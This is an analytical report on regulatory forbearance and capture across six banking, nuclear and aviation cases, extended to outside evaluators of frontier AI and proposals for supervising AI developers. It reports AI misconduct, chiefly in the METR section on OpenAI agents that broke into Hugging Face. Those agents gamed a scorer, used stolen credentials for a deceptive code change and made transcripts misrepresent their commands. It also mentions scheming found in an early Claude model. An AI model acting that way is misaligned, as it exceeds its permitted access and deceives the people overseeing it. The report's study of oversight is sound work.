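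A second reviewer helps only if they have time to look at the evidence and a reason to disagree. A supervisor at the patent office must by law review every junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". The supervisors are busy with their own cases, and their managers reward them for how many applications their group completes. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges took their own readings, and an auditor whose figures did not match theirs could lose money. Having reviewers examine a random sample of cases from scratch would bring an agency closer to the Gujarat model than having them sign every file.

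Some of these results apply to other settings better than others. The banks in the alternation study were small, with average assets of roughly $100 million to $160 million in 1996, and had good ratings when they entered the alternation. Supervising a bank the size of SVB requires a larger team and many more decisions by senior officials. All the studies estimate average effects across many firms, but even a small amount of leniency could be disastrous at a nuclear plant.

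The colleges in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's measurement within days and compare the results. Supervisors can similarly recheck a bank's loan values or the thickness of a reactor's steel. Judgments about the quality of a board of directors or a company's attitude to safety are much harder to check, because two careful reviewers may honestly disagree.

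## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Officials could have acted earlier in all six cases, but they held back for different reasons.

| Case | What the supervisor knew | When it could have acted | What it did | Who pressed for delay | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvent thrifts | Many had no capital left, though its own accounting hid how many | From about 1981 | Loosened its rules and left them open | The administration throughout; thrifts and Congress from 1985 | A bet on interest rates and a lack of money, then political pressure |
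| Lincoln Savings | Lincoln had broken investment limits and hidden losses | May 1987 | Started a new examination; seized Lincoln in April 1989 | Keating and five senators | Political pressure and a new chairman's caution |
| Davis-Besse | Its nozzles had probably cracked; inspectors had also seen signs of leaks | November 2001 | Dropped a draft shutdown order and accepted a later date | FirstEnergy | Failure to understand information it already had |
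| New York Fed at Goldman Sachs | Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy probably fell short | Early 2012 | Pressed an examiner to change her finding, then dismissed her | Her managers | Internal deference and doubts about legal power |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Little about MCAS before approval; more after the first crash | Before March 2017, with better questions; again from late 2018 | Approved the aircraft, then left it flying after the first crash | Nobody openly; Boeing withheld facts | Concealment and lost expertise, then misjudgement |
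| Silicon Valley Bank | Its plans for a cash shortage were weak | From November 2021 | Issued findings and spent seven months drafting an agreement | Nobody outside the agencies, as far as is known | Slow consensus among several offices |

The New York Fed case differs from the others because no known loss followed. In both that case and SVB, the known resistance came from other officials rather than the banks. None of the six cases fully meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Lincoln comes closest, because Keating openly hoped his donations would win support, but the Bank Board's new chairman had his own reasons for waiting.

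### A recurring sequence

When supervisors act late, the reasons are often similar. They check a firm less because it has a good reputation, and the firm supplies most of the evidence about its condition. Officials who want to act then have to prove that the firm is dangerous, when the firm should have to show that it is safe. Delay also looks less damaging than an intervention that everyone will notice.

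| Case | Reputation lowered scrutiny | Firm supplied key evidence | Officials had to prove danger | Delay looked cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvent thrifts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lincoln Savings | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Davis-Besse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York Fed at Goldman Sachs | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | After the first crash | After the first crash |
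| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Davis-Besse fits the whole pattern, but Lincoln does not, because its examiners distrusted it from early on and found the unreported losses themselves. There is also no sign that the New York Fed checked Goldman less because of its reputation. Goldman supplied the key evidence, but that evidence counted against it.

Before the MAX was approved, the law required Boeing to show that the design was safe, but Boeing's own employees judged much of the evidence. The people who would have objected did not understand MCAS, so the FAA was not weighing the consequences of delay at that stage. By the time of the first crash, the aircraft had its certificate, so the FAA needed a reason to ground it.

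Delay offered SVB's supervisors little obvious benefit. They had already decided that the bank needed an informal agreement and were drafting it, and the public would not normally have seen it.

The most consistent feature of the cases is that the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to act. The NRC manager asked his staff whether anyone thought Davis-Besse was unsafe, the Bank Board's chairman found the evidence against Lincoln insufficient, and officials wanted more support before they downgraded SVB. SVB's supervisors said that new expectations had raised the standard of proof, but the blogger bankregblog was somewhat sceptical of this in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. Beim had described similar habits at the New York Fed in 2009, so the problem is probably older than those expectations.

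### Why an honest supervisor waits too long

A supervisor with no corrupt motive can still wait too long if the cost of acting is more visible than the cost of waiting. Suppose closing a troubled bank today would cost the public $100 million. If she leaves it open, each quarter there is a 10 percent chance that it collapses at a cost of $400 million, a 15 percent chance that it recovers at no cost, and a 75 percent chance that nothing changes.

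If the supervisor never steps in, the bank has a 40 percent chance of eventually collapsing (10 ÷ 25). Waiting therefore costs the public $160 million on average, and she should close the bank today.

The supervisor counts the full $100 million cost of closure, because the decision is hers and the owners will blame her for it. But she counts only half the cost of a collapse, because the insurer pays, her colleagues share the blame and she may have changed jobs by then. She therefore waits, because waiting seems to her to cost only $80 million.

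She may not intend to wait long. Suppose she plans to wait one quarter and then close the bank if nothing has changed. This costs the public $115 million on average (0.10 × 400 + 0.75 × 100), more than closing it today. By her own count it costs only $95 million (0.10 × 200 + 0.75 × 100). If nothing has changed at the end of the quarter, she faces the same choice and waits again.

More generally, let C be the cost of acting, L the loss from a collapse, q the chance of an eventual collapse and s the share of the loss she counts. If the alternative is to wait indefinitely, the public wants her to act when qL > C, but she acts only when sqL > C. With the figures above, she should act once the chance of collapse exceeds 25 percent, but she waits until it exceeds 50 percent. If she counted less than a quarter of the loss, she would never act.

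A promised job at the bank would give the supervisor another reason to wait, but the model predicts delay even without one, so delay alone is poor evidence of capture. The model also shows why prompt corrective action makes her justify each 90-day extension to another agency. Otherwise, she could put off closure quarter after quarter without anyone noticing.

The example leaves out anything she might learn by waiting, which is sometimes a good reason to wait. The same reasoning can make officials too strict if they expect blame for an accident but none for an unnecessary shutdown. It therefore doesn't explain well why the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, since everyone would blame the agency for a second one. More probably, officials thought another crash was unlikely before Boeing fixed the software.

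### Reputation and complaints

In 1993 the economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modelled a bank supervisor who wants a reputation for good monitoring. She first tries to stop a bank from taking too much risk and later decides whether to close it. Closing it suggests that her monitoring failed, so she does it later than would be best for the public. Her leniency also leads the bank to take more risk in the first place. In the earlier example, a supervisor who would pay $30 million to avoid the embarrassment waits to close the bank until the chance of collapse exceeds 65 percent.

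Kane and Yu's view that FSLIC officials were protecting their careers fits this model. SVB fits it less well. The team that hesitated to downgrade the bank in 2021 was new and had not given it the satisfactory rating, although a downgrade would have embarrassed colleagues who had.

In Boot and Thakor's model, a regulator's concern for its reputation is selfish and makes supervision worse. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, argue that this concern can justify forbearance. In their model, depositors rely on the regulator to keep out unsound banks. When it closes one, they lose confidence in its judgement and may withdraw their money from other banks it supervises, even if the banks' assets have nothing in common. Secretly letting the weak bank stay open can then be best for the public.

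This holds only for a regulator with a middling reputation. The other banks survive the bad news if its reputation is strong, and if it is very weak, the regulator is so poor at judging banks that the ones it approved are not worth protecting. Morrison and White point out that the British bank Northern Rock suffered a run after the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it, whereas HBOS and RBS received secret loans and did not. But their argument assumes that the regulator acts for the public, and outsiders cannot check this while the rescue is secret. They also accept that people who expect secret rescues are less willing to deposit money.

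A firm can damage a regulator's reputation by complaining. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a firm that publicises a regulator's mistake if she was too tough and keeps quiet if she was too generous. Able regulators still follow the evidence, because the firm will seldom catch them in a mistake. Less able ones are sometimes generous whatever the evidence, to keep their mistakes from being publicised, even though the firm offers them no favours.

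Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate US electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, a commission can open a review to lower its prices, which the utility would rather avoid. If longer terms make commissioners easier to capture, commissioners with longer terms should open fewer of these reviews. If commissioners instead fear that complaints might hurt their chances of getting another job, those with longer terms should worry less and open more reviews.

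Leaver found no sign of the first pattern and considerable support for the second. Moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average, and by 12 points where operating costs were lowest. An extra year in the term was also associated with prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, or $7 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

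Utility commissions decide largely in public, but a bank cannot easily publicise a confidential finding. It can still complain to the examiner's superiors or to politicians. Edwin Gray left the Lincoln decision to his successor because Keating had attacked him so often. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* describes a letter from senators about reports that Bowman may have pressured or removed bank examiners after bank executives complained to her. Even if the reports are wrong, examiners who believe them have a reason to avoid provoking complaints.

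### Favours and repeated dealings

Regulators and firms can also trade favours. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a principal, such as a legislature, that relies on a supervisor to report on an agent, such as a firm. A supervisor who earns the same whatever she reports has no reason to lie unless the firm can secretly reward her, in which case both can gain from a favourable report. If the principal has no other evidence, the supervisor's reports may then be worthless, however much it pays her.

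These rewards are usually not money. Tirole's examples include jobs for officials, a contractor's willingness to take the blame for the officials' failures, and mutual affection and respect. Such rewards are hard to prove. For example, a firm that hires an official can say it wanted the official's talent.

No court will enforce such a bargain, so each side has to trust the other, which is easier if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose that dropping a finding exposes an examiner to a risk she would pay $3,000 to avoid, and that the firm does her favours worth $1,000 a year in return. She gains if she stays at the firm for five years but loses if her agency moves her after two.

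*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) also derives capture from repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. The outcome depends on how much the politicians, the regulator and the firm each value the future, and on what each knows. Institutions can also limit the group's influence. An agency therefore does not necessarily become more captured as it ages, which may help explain why Meier and Plumlee found no such tendency.

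A supervisor can do a firm a favour by hiding what she found or by not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the second possibility to Tirole's model. Not looking would probably be harder for investigators to detect, because it would leave no suppressed finding in the files.

The six cases offer little direct evidence of either kind of bargain between a government supervisor and a firm. The San Francisco staff knew Lincoln better than officials in Washington did, yet they were the ones who wanted to seize it. The enforcement action against SVB stalled under a fairly new team. Staff in Boeing's certification unit fit the theory best, because they depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. Tirole warns that visible collusion understates the problem, since organisations already restrict supervisors to prevent it.

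Tirole's remedies are shorter relationships, outside checkers and fixed rules that leave officials little discretion. Under fixed rules, however, an official may have to follow a rule even when she knows it does not suit the case. Leaver's results are also evidence against short terms. How long an examiner should stay with one firm therefore depends partly on whether favours or complaints are the greater danger.

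### Why the cases differ

Bank losses usually build up over months or years, so a supervisor can measure them and set a threshold for action. A reactor or an aircraft may seem to work normally until it fails, and a long safe period is weak evidence that the risk of an accident is low. With a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent, and with a 5 percent chance each year it is still about 60 percent. Supervisors of reactors and aircraft therefore have to take small signs seriously, such as rust in a filter or a test pilot's slow reaction. SVB had both kinds of problem, because its bond losses grew throughout 2022 and its depositors then ran within two days.

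Delegation affects whether the supervisor learns of a problem. The Fed's examiners found SVB's weak liquidity planning but failed to get it fixed. With the MAX, Boeing's employees did most of the checking, and information about the most serious dangers never reached the FAA engineers who needed it. An enforcement deadline might have helped at SVB, but it would not have helped the FAA before the agency approved the aircraft. Keeping the checks inside government is not enough either, since the NRC's own inspectors saw signs of the leaks at Davis-Besse and did not understand them.

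Political pressure is usually easier to trace than pressure from colleagues. Romer and Weingast could compare what the Bank Board asked for with what Congress allowed, and an official took notes when the senators met Lincoln's supervisors. Inside an agency, colleagues can delay an action without forbidding it by asking for more evidence, which looks like ordinary quality control. Stronger protection from politicians might have helped the San Francisco staff in 1987, but it would not have sped up the offices drafting SVB's agreement.

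### Hindsight, hidden successes and loose accusations

Warnings look clearer to investigators than they did to supervisors, because investigators know which firm failed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 banks will fail, and that examiners see serious warning signs at 18 of those 20 and at 196 of the 980 sound banks. An investigator who studies only the failures finds warnings in nine cases out of ten, but a bank with those signs has only about an 8 percent chance of failing (18 ÷ 214). SVB had 31 open findings, while the largest firms under the New York Fed averaged about 60 each in 2014. Those firms were much bigger, but the comparison shows that a long list of findings does not mean a bank is about to fail.

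The Federal Reserve argued that "some distance" from the events of 2023 would let it judge them more objectively in its new review. Distance may make officials less defensive, but it also makes the uncertainty they faced harder to recall. Even the date when supervisors knew enough is open to interpretation. In her September 2026 speech, Bowman put it at March 2022, based on what supervisors should have known. A month later she said they had known of the major vulnerabilities at least nine months before the failure, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026).

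The defence that critics are judging with hindsight is weaker where officials had already concluded that they should act. The San Francisco staff recommended seizing Lincoln in May 1987, and SVB's supervisors planned their agreement with the bank in August 2022. The defence applies at least partly to the NRC, which had not foreseen the hole at Davis-Besse.

The choice of cases is also biased, because successes stay confidential. The most important firms that the New York Fed supervised must have resolved hundreds of supervisory findings between 2011 and 2014 without the public knowing. Some of those fixes may have prevented serious losses, and others may have been only paperwork. The six failures can show how supervision goes wrong, but not how often, and they cannot show that supervisors should generally be stricter.

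Critics can also use "capture" to describe almost any mistake. If they call a lenient regulator captured, and call a strict one captured because it protects big firms from smaller rivals, no decision could be evidence against the accusation. The label also encourages the wrong remedies. Banning regulators from later working in the industry they oversee would not have sped up the SVB agreement or taught the NRC's inspectors to recognise corrosion.

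It is also a mistake to rule out capture just because nobody can prove it. When the evidence doesn't show whether capture or honest error led a supervisor to defer, "deference of unknown cause" is more accurate than either label.

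## AI developers and the outside bodies that test their models

Unlike the supervisors in the six cases, most of the outside bodies that now test frontier AI models have no power over the firms they watch. They see a model because its developer lets them, and if they find something wrong, they can only tell the developer, the government or the public. Such a body has no requirement to enforce, so it cannot forbear, but it can still describe a danger more mildly than the evidence warrants or agree not to look for it.

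The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are government bodies that test models but do not regulate them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act. METR is an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own.

| Body | Legal basis | Who grants access and can withdraw it | Who pays | Who controls publication | Can it compel a change? |
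|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Voluntary agreements | The developer | US government | The administration | No |
| UK institute | Voluntary agreements; no statutory powers when founded | The developer | UK government | The institute, which withholds sensitive details | No |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | The law | European Union | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | Yes |
| METR | An agreement with each developer | The developer | Donors; developers supply free computing credits | METR, subject to the developer's terms | No |

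Only the EU AI Office comes close to supervising AI developers continuously. The two government institutes may test one developer's models year after year, but they have no discretion over what to demand of that developer.

### The US centre

The Commerce Department created the US centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre therefore has to promote the industry as well as test its products, a combination Bernstein warned about in 1961. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

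In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in renegotiated form. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see what a model can do. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so developers do not have to act on the results.

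Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has not written the centre's duties into law, so an administration can change them by itself. A presidential order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them; an earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that developers may feel obliged to take part because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. That would give officials some leverage, but outsiders could not tell whether officials had used it or let a matter drop.

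A body without powers depends heavily on publishing its findings, and the US centre has stopped doing so. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, reported that administration officials told the centre in June 2026 to pause its public reports while they put the new order into effect. The White House settled the details of new voluntary hacking tests in August, but an official did not immediately say how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The testing framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

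None of these accounts describes a developer asking for the silence. That November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has no permanent director.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings out of deference to the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding. Neither report identifies a finding that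 anyone has changed, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change while the centre publishes nothing.

### The British institute and the EU AI Office

When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. The institute tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements, and the developer decides what to do about the results. In late 2024 the institute and its US counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This shows that government testers can report on a named model without losing all access to its developer.

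The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, including its source code. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can therefore forbear, unlike the other bodies. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Act delayed the power to fine them until August 2026, so there is hardly any record by which to judge the Office.

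Regulators also depend on developers for much of their information. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that a developer must reassess a high-risk model when its capabilities change materially, but decides for itself which changes are material. The law requires a detailed report when a model goes on the market, but for a model used only inside the company, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety policies. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators need information to decide where to look, but can often get it only by looking.

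Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. The Davis-Besse plant had such inspectors, but they did not understand what they saw. Similar access would still help AI regulators, but they would also need staff who can recognise warning signs in a company's internal records.

### Possible routes to deference

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the main early study of industry influence on AI policy and draws on interviews with 17 policy experts. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy. Ten pointed to influence over academics, nine to companies' control of information, and seven to cultural capture through the industry's high status. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be weak, missing or aimed at the wrong goals.

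These interviews record what informed people thought was happening, but they do not measure the effect on any decision. They also concern policymaking more than testing. Since then, the most specific evidence about testing has come from the evaluators' own disclosures.

In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. A developer with that power can object to a sentence without anyone outside the two organizations learning what it said.

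METR also had to take some facts on trust. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. This resembles the NRC's reliance on FirstEnergy's answers about its reactor, although METR had also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance.

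People move between developers and evaluators, partly because few others have the necessary skills. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the organisation where METR began and became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute as research director. In April 2026 the Trump administration chose a former Anthropic researcher to run the US centre, then changed its mind within days. None of these moves shows that an evaluator was lenient towards a past or future employer. The studies of other agencies linked such moves to toughness in some cases and favouritism in others.

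Evaluators and developers also do research together. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, began in Britain in 2023 with philanthropic money. In 2025 it published joint work with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. Such collaboration gives evaluators access they could not otherwise get, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Apollo has nonetheless given a developer unwelcome advice. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that the model often schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing that version even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model, then released a later version after deciding for itself that the problem was largely fixed.

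### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of this work in unusual detail, so outsiders can see what the evaluators did and did not control.

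Two METR employees and one from Redwood were due to work at OpenAI's offices for two days. In their first draft, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and in their second, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each draft, and they worked there for six days in total. Their criticism led to more access in this case, although OpenAI could have refused.

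OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. By the third visit the investigators had about 1,300, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on an improvised message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

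The outside testers could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, an internal prototype that OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly either, and they had only OpenAI's word for some facts, such as whether anything important had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, using about $400,000 of free credits, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model's summaries were sometimes too charitable. One described an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful code change under an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Bank examiners who rely on summaries by a bank's staff have a similar problem, but they can question the staff who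 wrote them.

The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Some had also worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run.

### What OpenAI kept control of

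The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR did not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which had begun in May, or their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The terms also excluded the questions a safety regulator would probably most want answered: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

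OpenAI published its own account on the same day, which METR had not seen in advance. OpenAI wrote that the agents' activity had not affected its customers' data. That may well be right, but METR did not confirm it because the extent of the security breach was outside METR's terms. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's account also left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents.

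OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used, and METR changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

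METR depends on good relations with developers, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but said it stood by its conclusions. This is the clearest documented case of an AI evaluator taking a developer's reaction into account. It resembles Leaver's theory that officials become more generous to avoid complaints, though METR's stated worry was losing future disclosures.

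A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a post of the report on the forum LessWrong, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. This overstates the standards of other industries, since polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. The commenter's other point, that METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill, is more convincing. Another reader thought the larger problem was how little METR had been allowed to investigate. The findings suggest the same, because METR reported serious misconduct by the agents within the scope it was given, while no outside body answered the questions that were excluded.

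### How evaluators protect their independence

METR's main financial safeguard is that it takes no payment from developers for its assessments. It does accept free credits, and in this case it disclosed them and their estimated amount. METR used the credits for work on OpenAI's own incident, so they were not much of a reward, but it could not have analysed so much data in the time available without them.

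Its other safeguards rely on disclosure. Before starting, METR and Redwood got OpenAI to agree that they could publish the scope and terms of the work. The report's first page states that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary for Redwood's readers, lists the main exclusions again. These terms look better than those for GPT-5, which required OpenAI to approve the whole text. They let readers account for OpenAI's influence but do not reduce that influence.

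In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by developers or evaluators they have selected. This overlooks the government institutes, but they also need a developer's permission. The Gujarat experiment changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them. METR has addressed only payment by refusing fees, and OpenAI can still choose someone else to investigate its next incident.

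## Proposals to supervise frontier AI developers continuously

Most outside testers of AI models cannot make a developer change anything. Several proposals would give that power to a government agency or an industry body, along with continuous access to the few companies that build the most capable models. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, but the US government had already begun to intervene without a dedicated law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in mid-2026 to make Anthropic disable a new model, Fable 5, and how the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the restrictions had been too strict or the decision to lift them too lenient.

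### Supervision by government

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay or undo a release, require changes to the model or revoke the company's licence.

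Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when the companies they oversee can pay them far more than the government does. Wills proposes to address this through careful design and good hiring, and hopes that some talented people will accept lower pay for the chance to make important decisions.

One version, dedicated continuous supervision, would give each developer its own permanent team of supervisors, as the Federal Reserve does for the largest banks. The team would rely mainly on frequent reports and automatic data feeds, and would sometimes investigate further, for example by repeating a safety test that gave a surprising result. Supporters argue that the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a new model internally, before any check at release. They accept that supervision is more prone to capture than most regulation, because supervisors have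 wide discretion and work confidentially.

The law would also have to specify whom to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach would suit continuous supervision, which follows what a company does between releases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines how such a system might work at a fictional company. A resident team of 10 to 12 examiners monitors the company, while separate specialists test for one kind of danger, such as hacking, at every developer. The specialists have 30 days and use tests the company has never seen. This separation is a sensible precaution, because the examiners who know the company's staff do not judge what its models can do. But in the scenario, when the specialists find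 a problem, the company and the examiners resolve it without the public knowing, so outsiders could not tell whether examiners had let a similar problem pass at another company.

### An industry-funded body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mark Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Google published its own proposal in June, and Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July. Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another proposal, which the White House was reviewing.

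Thomas gives the most detail on how to prevent capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, much as FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the supervisory body, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. If the body failed to write an adequate rule, the government agency above it could write one instead. The agency could also punish the body for failing to enforce its rules.

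The rule for appointing independent governors weakens these protections. A new one would need majority support from the industry governors as well as the independent ones, so the industry could keep out anyone it considered too strict. The levy is a better idea, and the Gujarat experiment gives some support for paying checkers from a central fund. But Google both develops models and sells computing power, so the levy would not fully separate the body from the companies it regulates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no AI company's money should influence the writing of safety standards, but that companies could pay for shared testing tools.

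Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. The thrift crisis suggests otherwise, because solvent thrifts opposed giving the FSLIC more money to close their insolvent rivals.

Thomas's original proposal, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, responds to the worry about capture by pointing out that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. A formal process would at least give the government and outside groups a defined role, which is better than lobbying if the body's meetings and drafts are public.

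### The developers' own plans

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans in June 2026. Under OpenAI's plan, the US testing centre would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the developer could also release the model if the centre missed its deadline. The centre's influence would therefore depend on whether it had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Anthropic proposed FAA-style testing, with the government able to block or reverse the release of models that failed.

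According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's later draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Private evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

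Anthropic said the bill represented its June proposals and was sensible policy. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The word "imminent" seems likely to cause trouble, because the NRC could not have shown in November 2001 that an accident at Davis-Besse was imminent. Only the postponed inspection could reveal the damage. The rule on fees also leaves a gap, since an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still want the developer to hire it again.

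### What lawmakers have passed or introduced

A Hoover Institution working paper notes that California and New York have laws in force that require frontier developers to disclose safety information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI policy elsewhere. Connecticut has authorised a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private organisations to certify AI developers. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil explains that certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.

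In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, Congress had three detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

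| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check the developer | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills's supervision | Academic proposal | Government supervisors | The supervisors |
| FINRA-style body | Proposed by Thomas and others | The body's staff | The body before release; its supervising agency afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | Private evaluators | The government, for imminent large-scale harm |
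| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Department |
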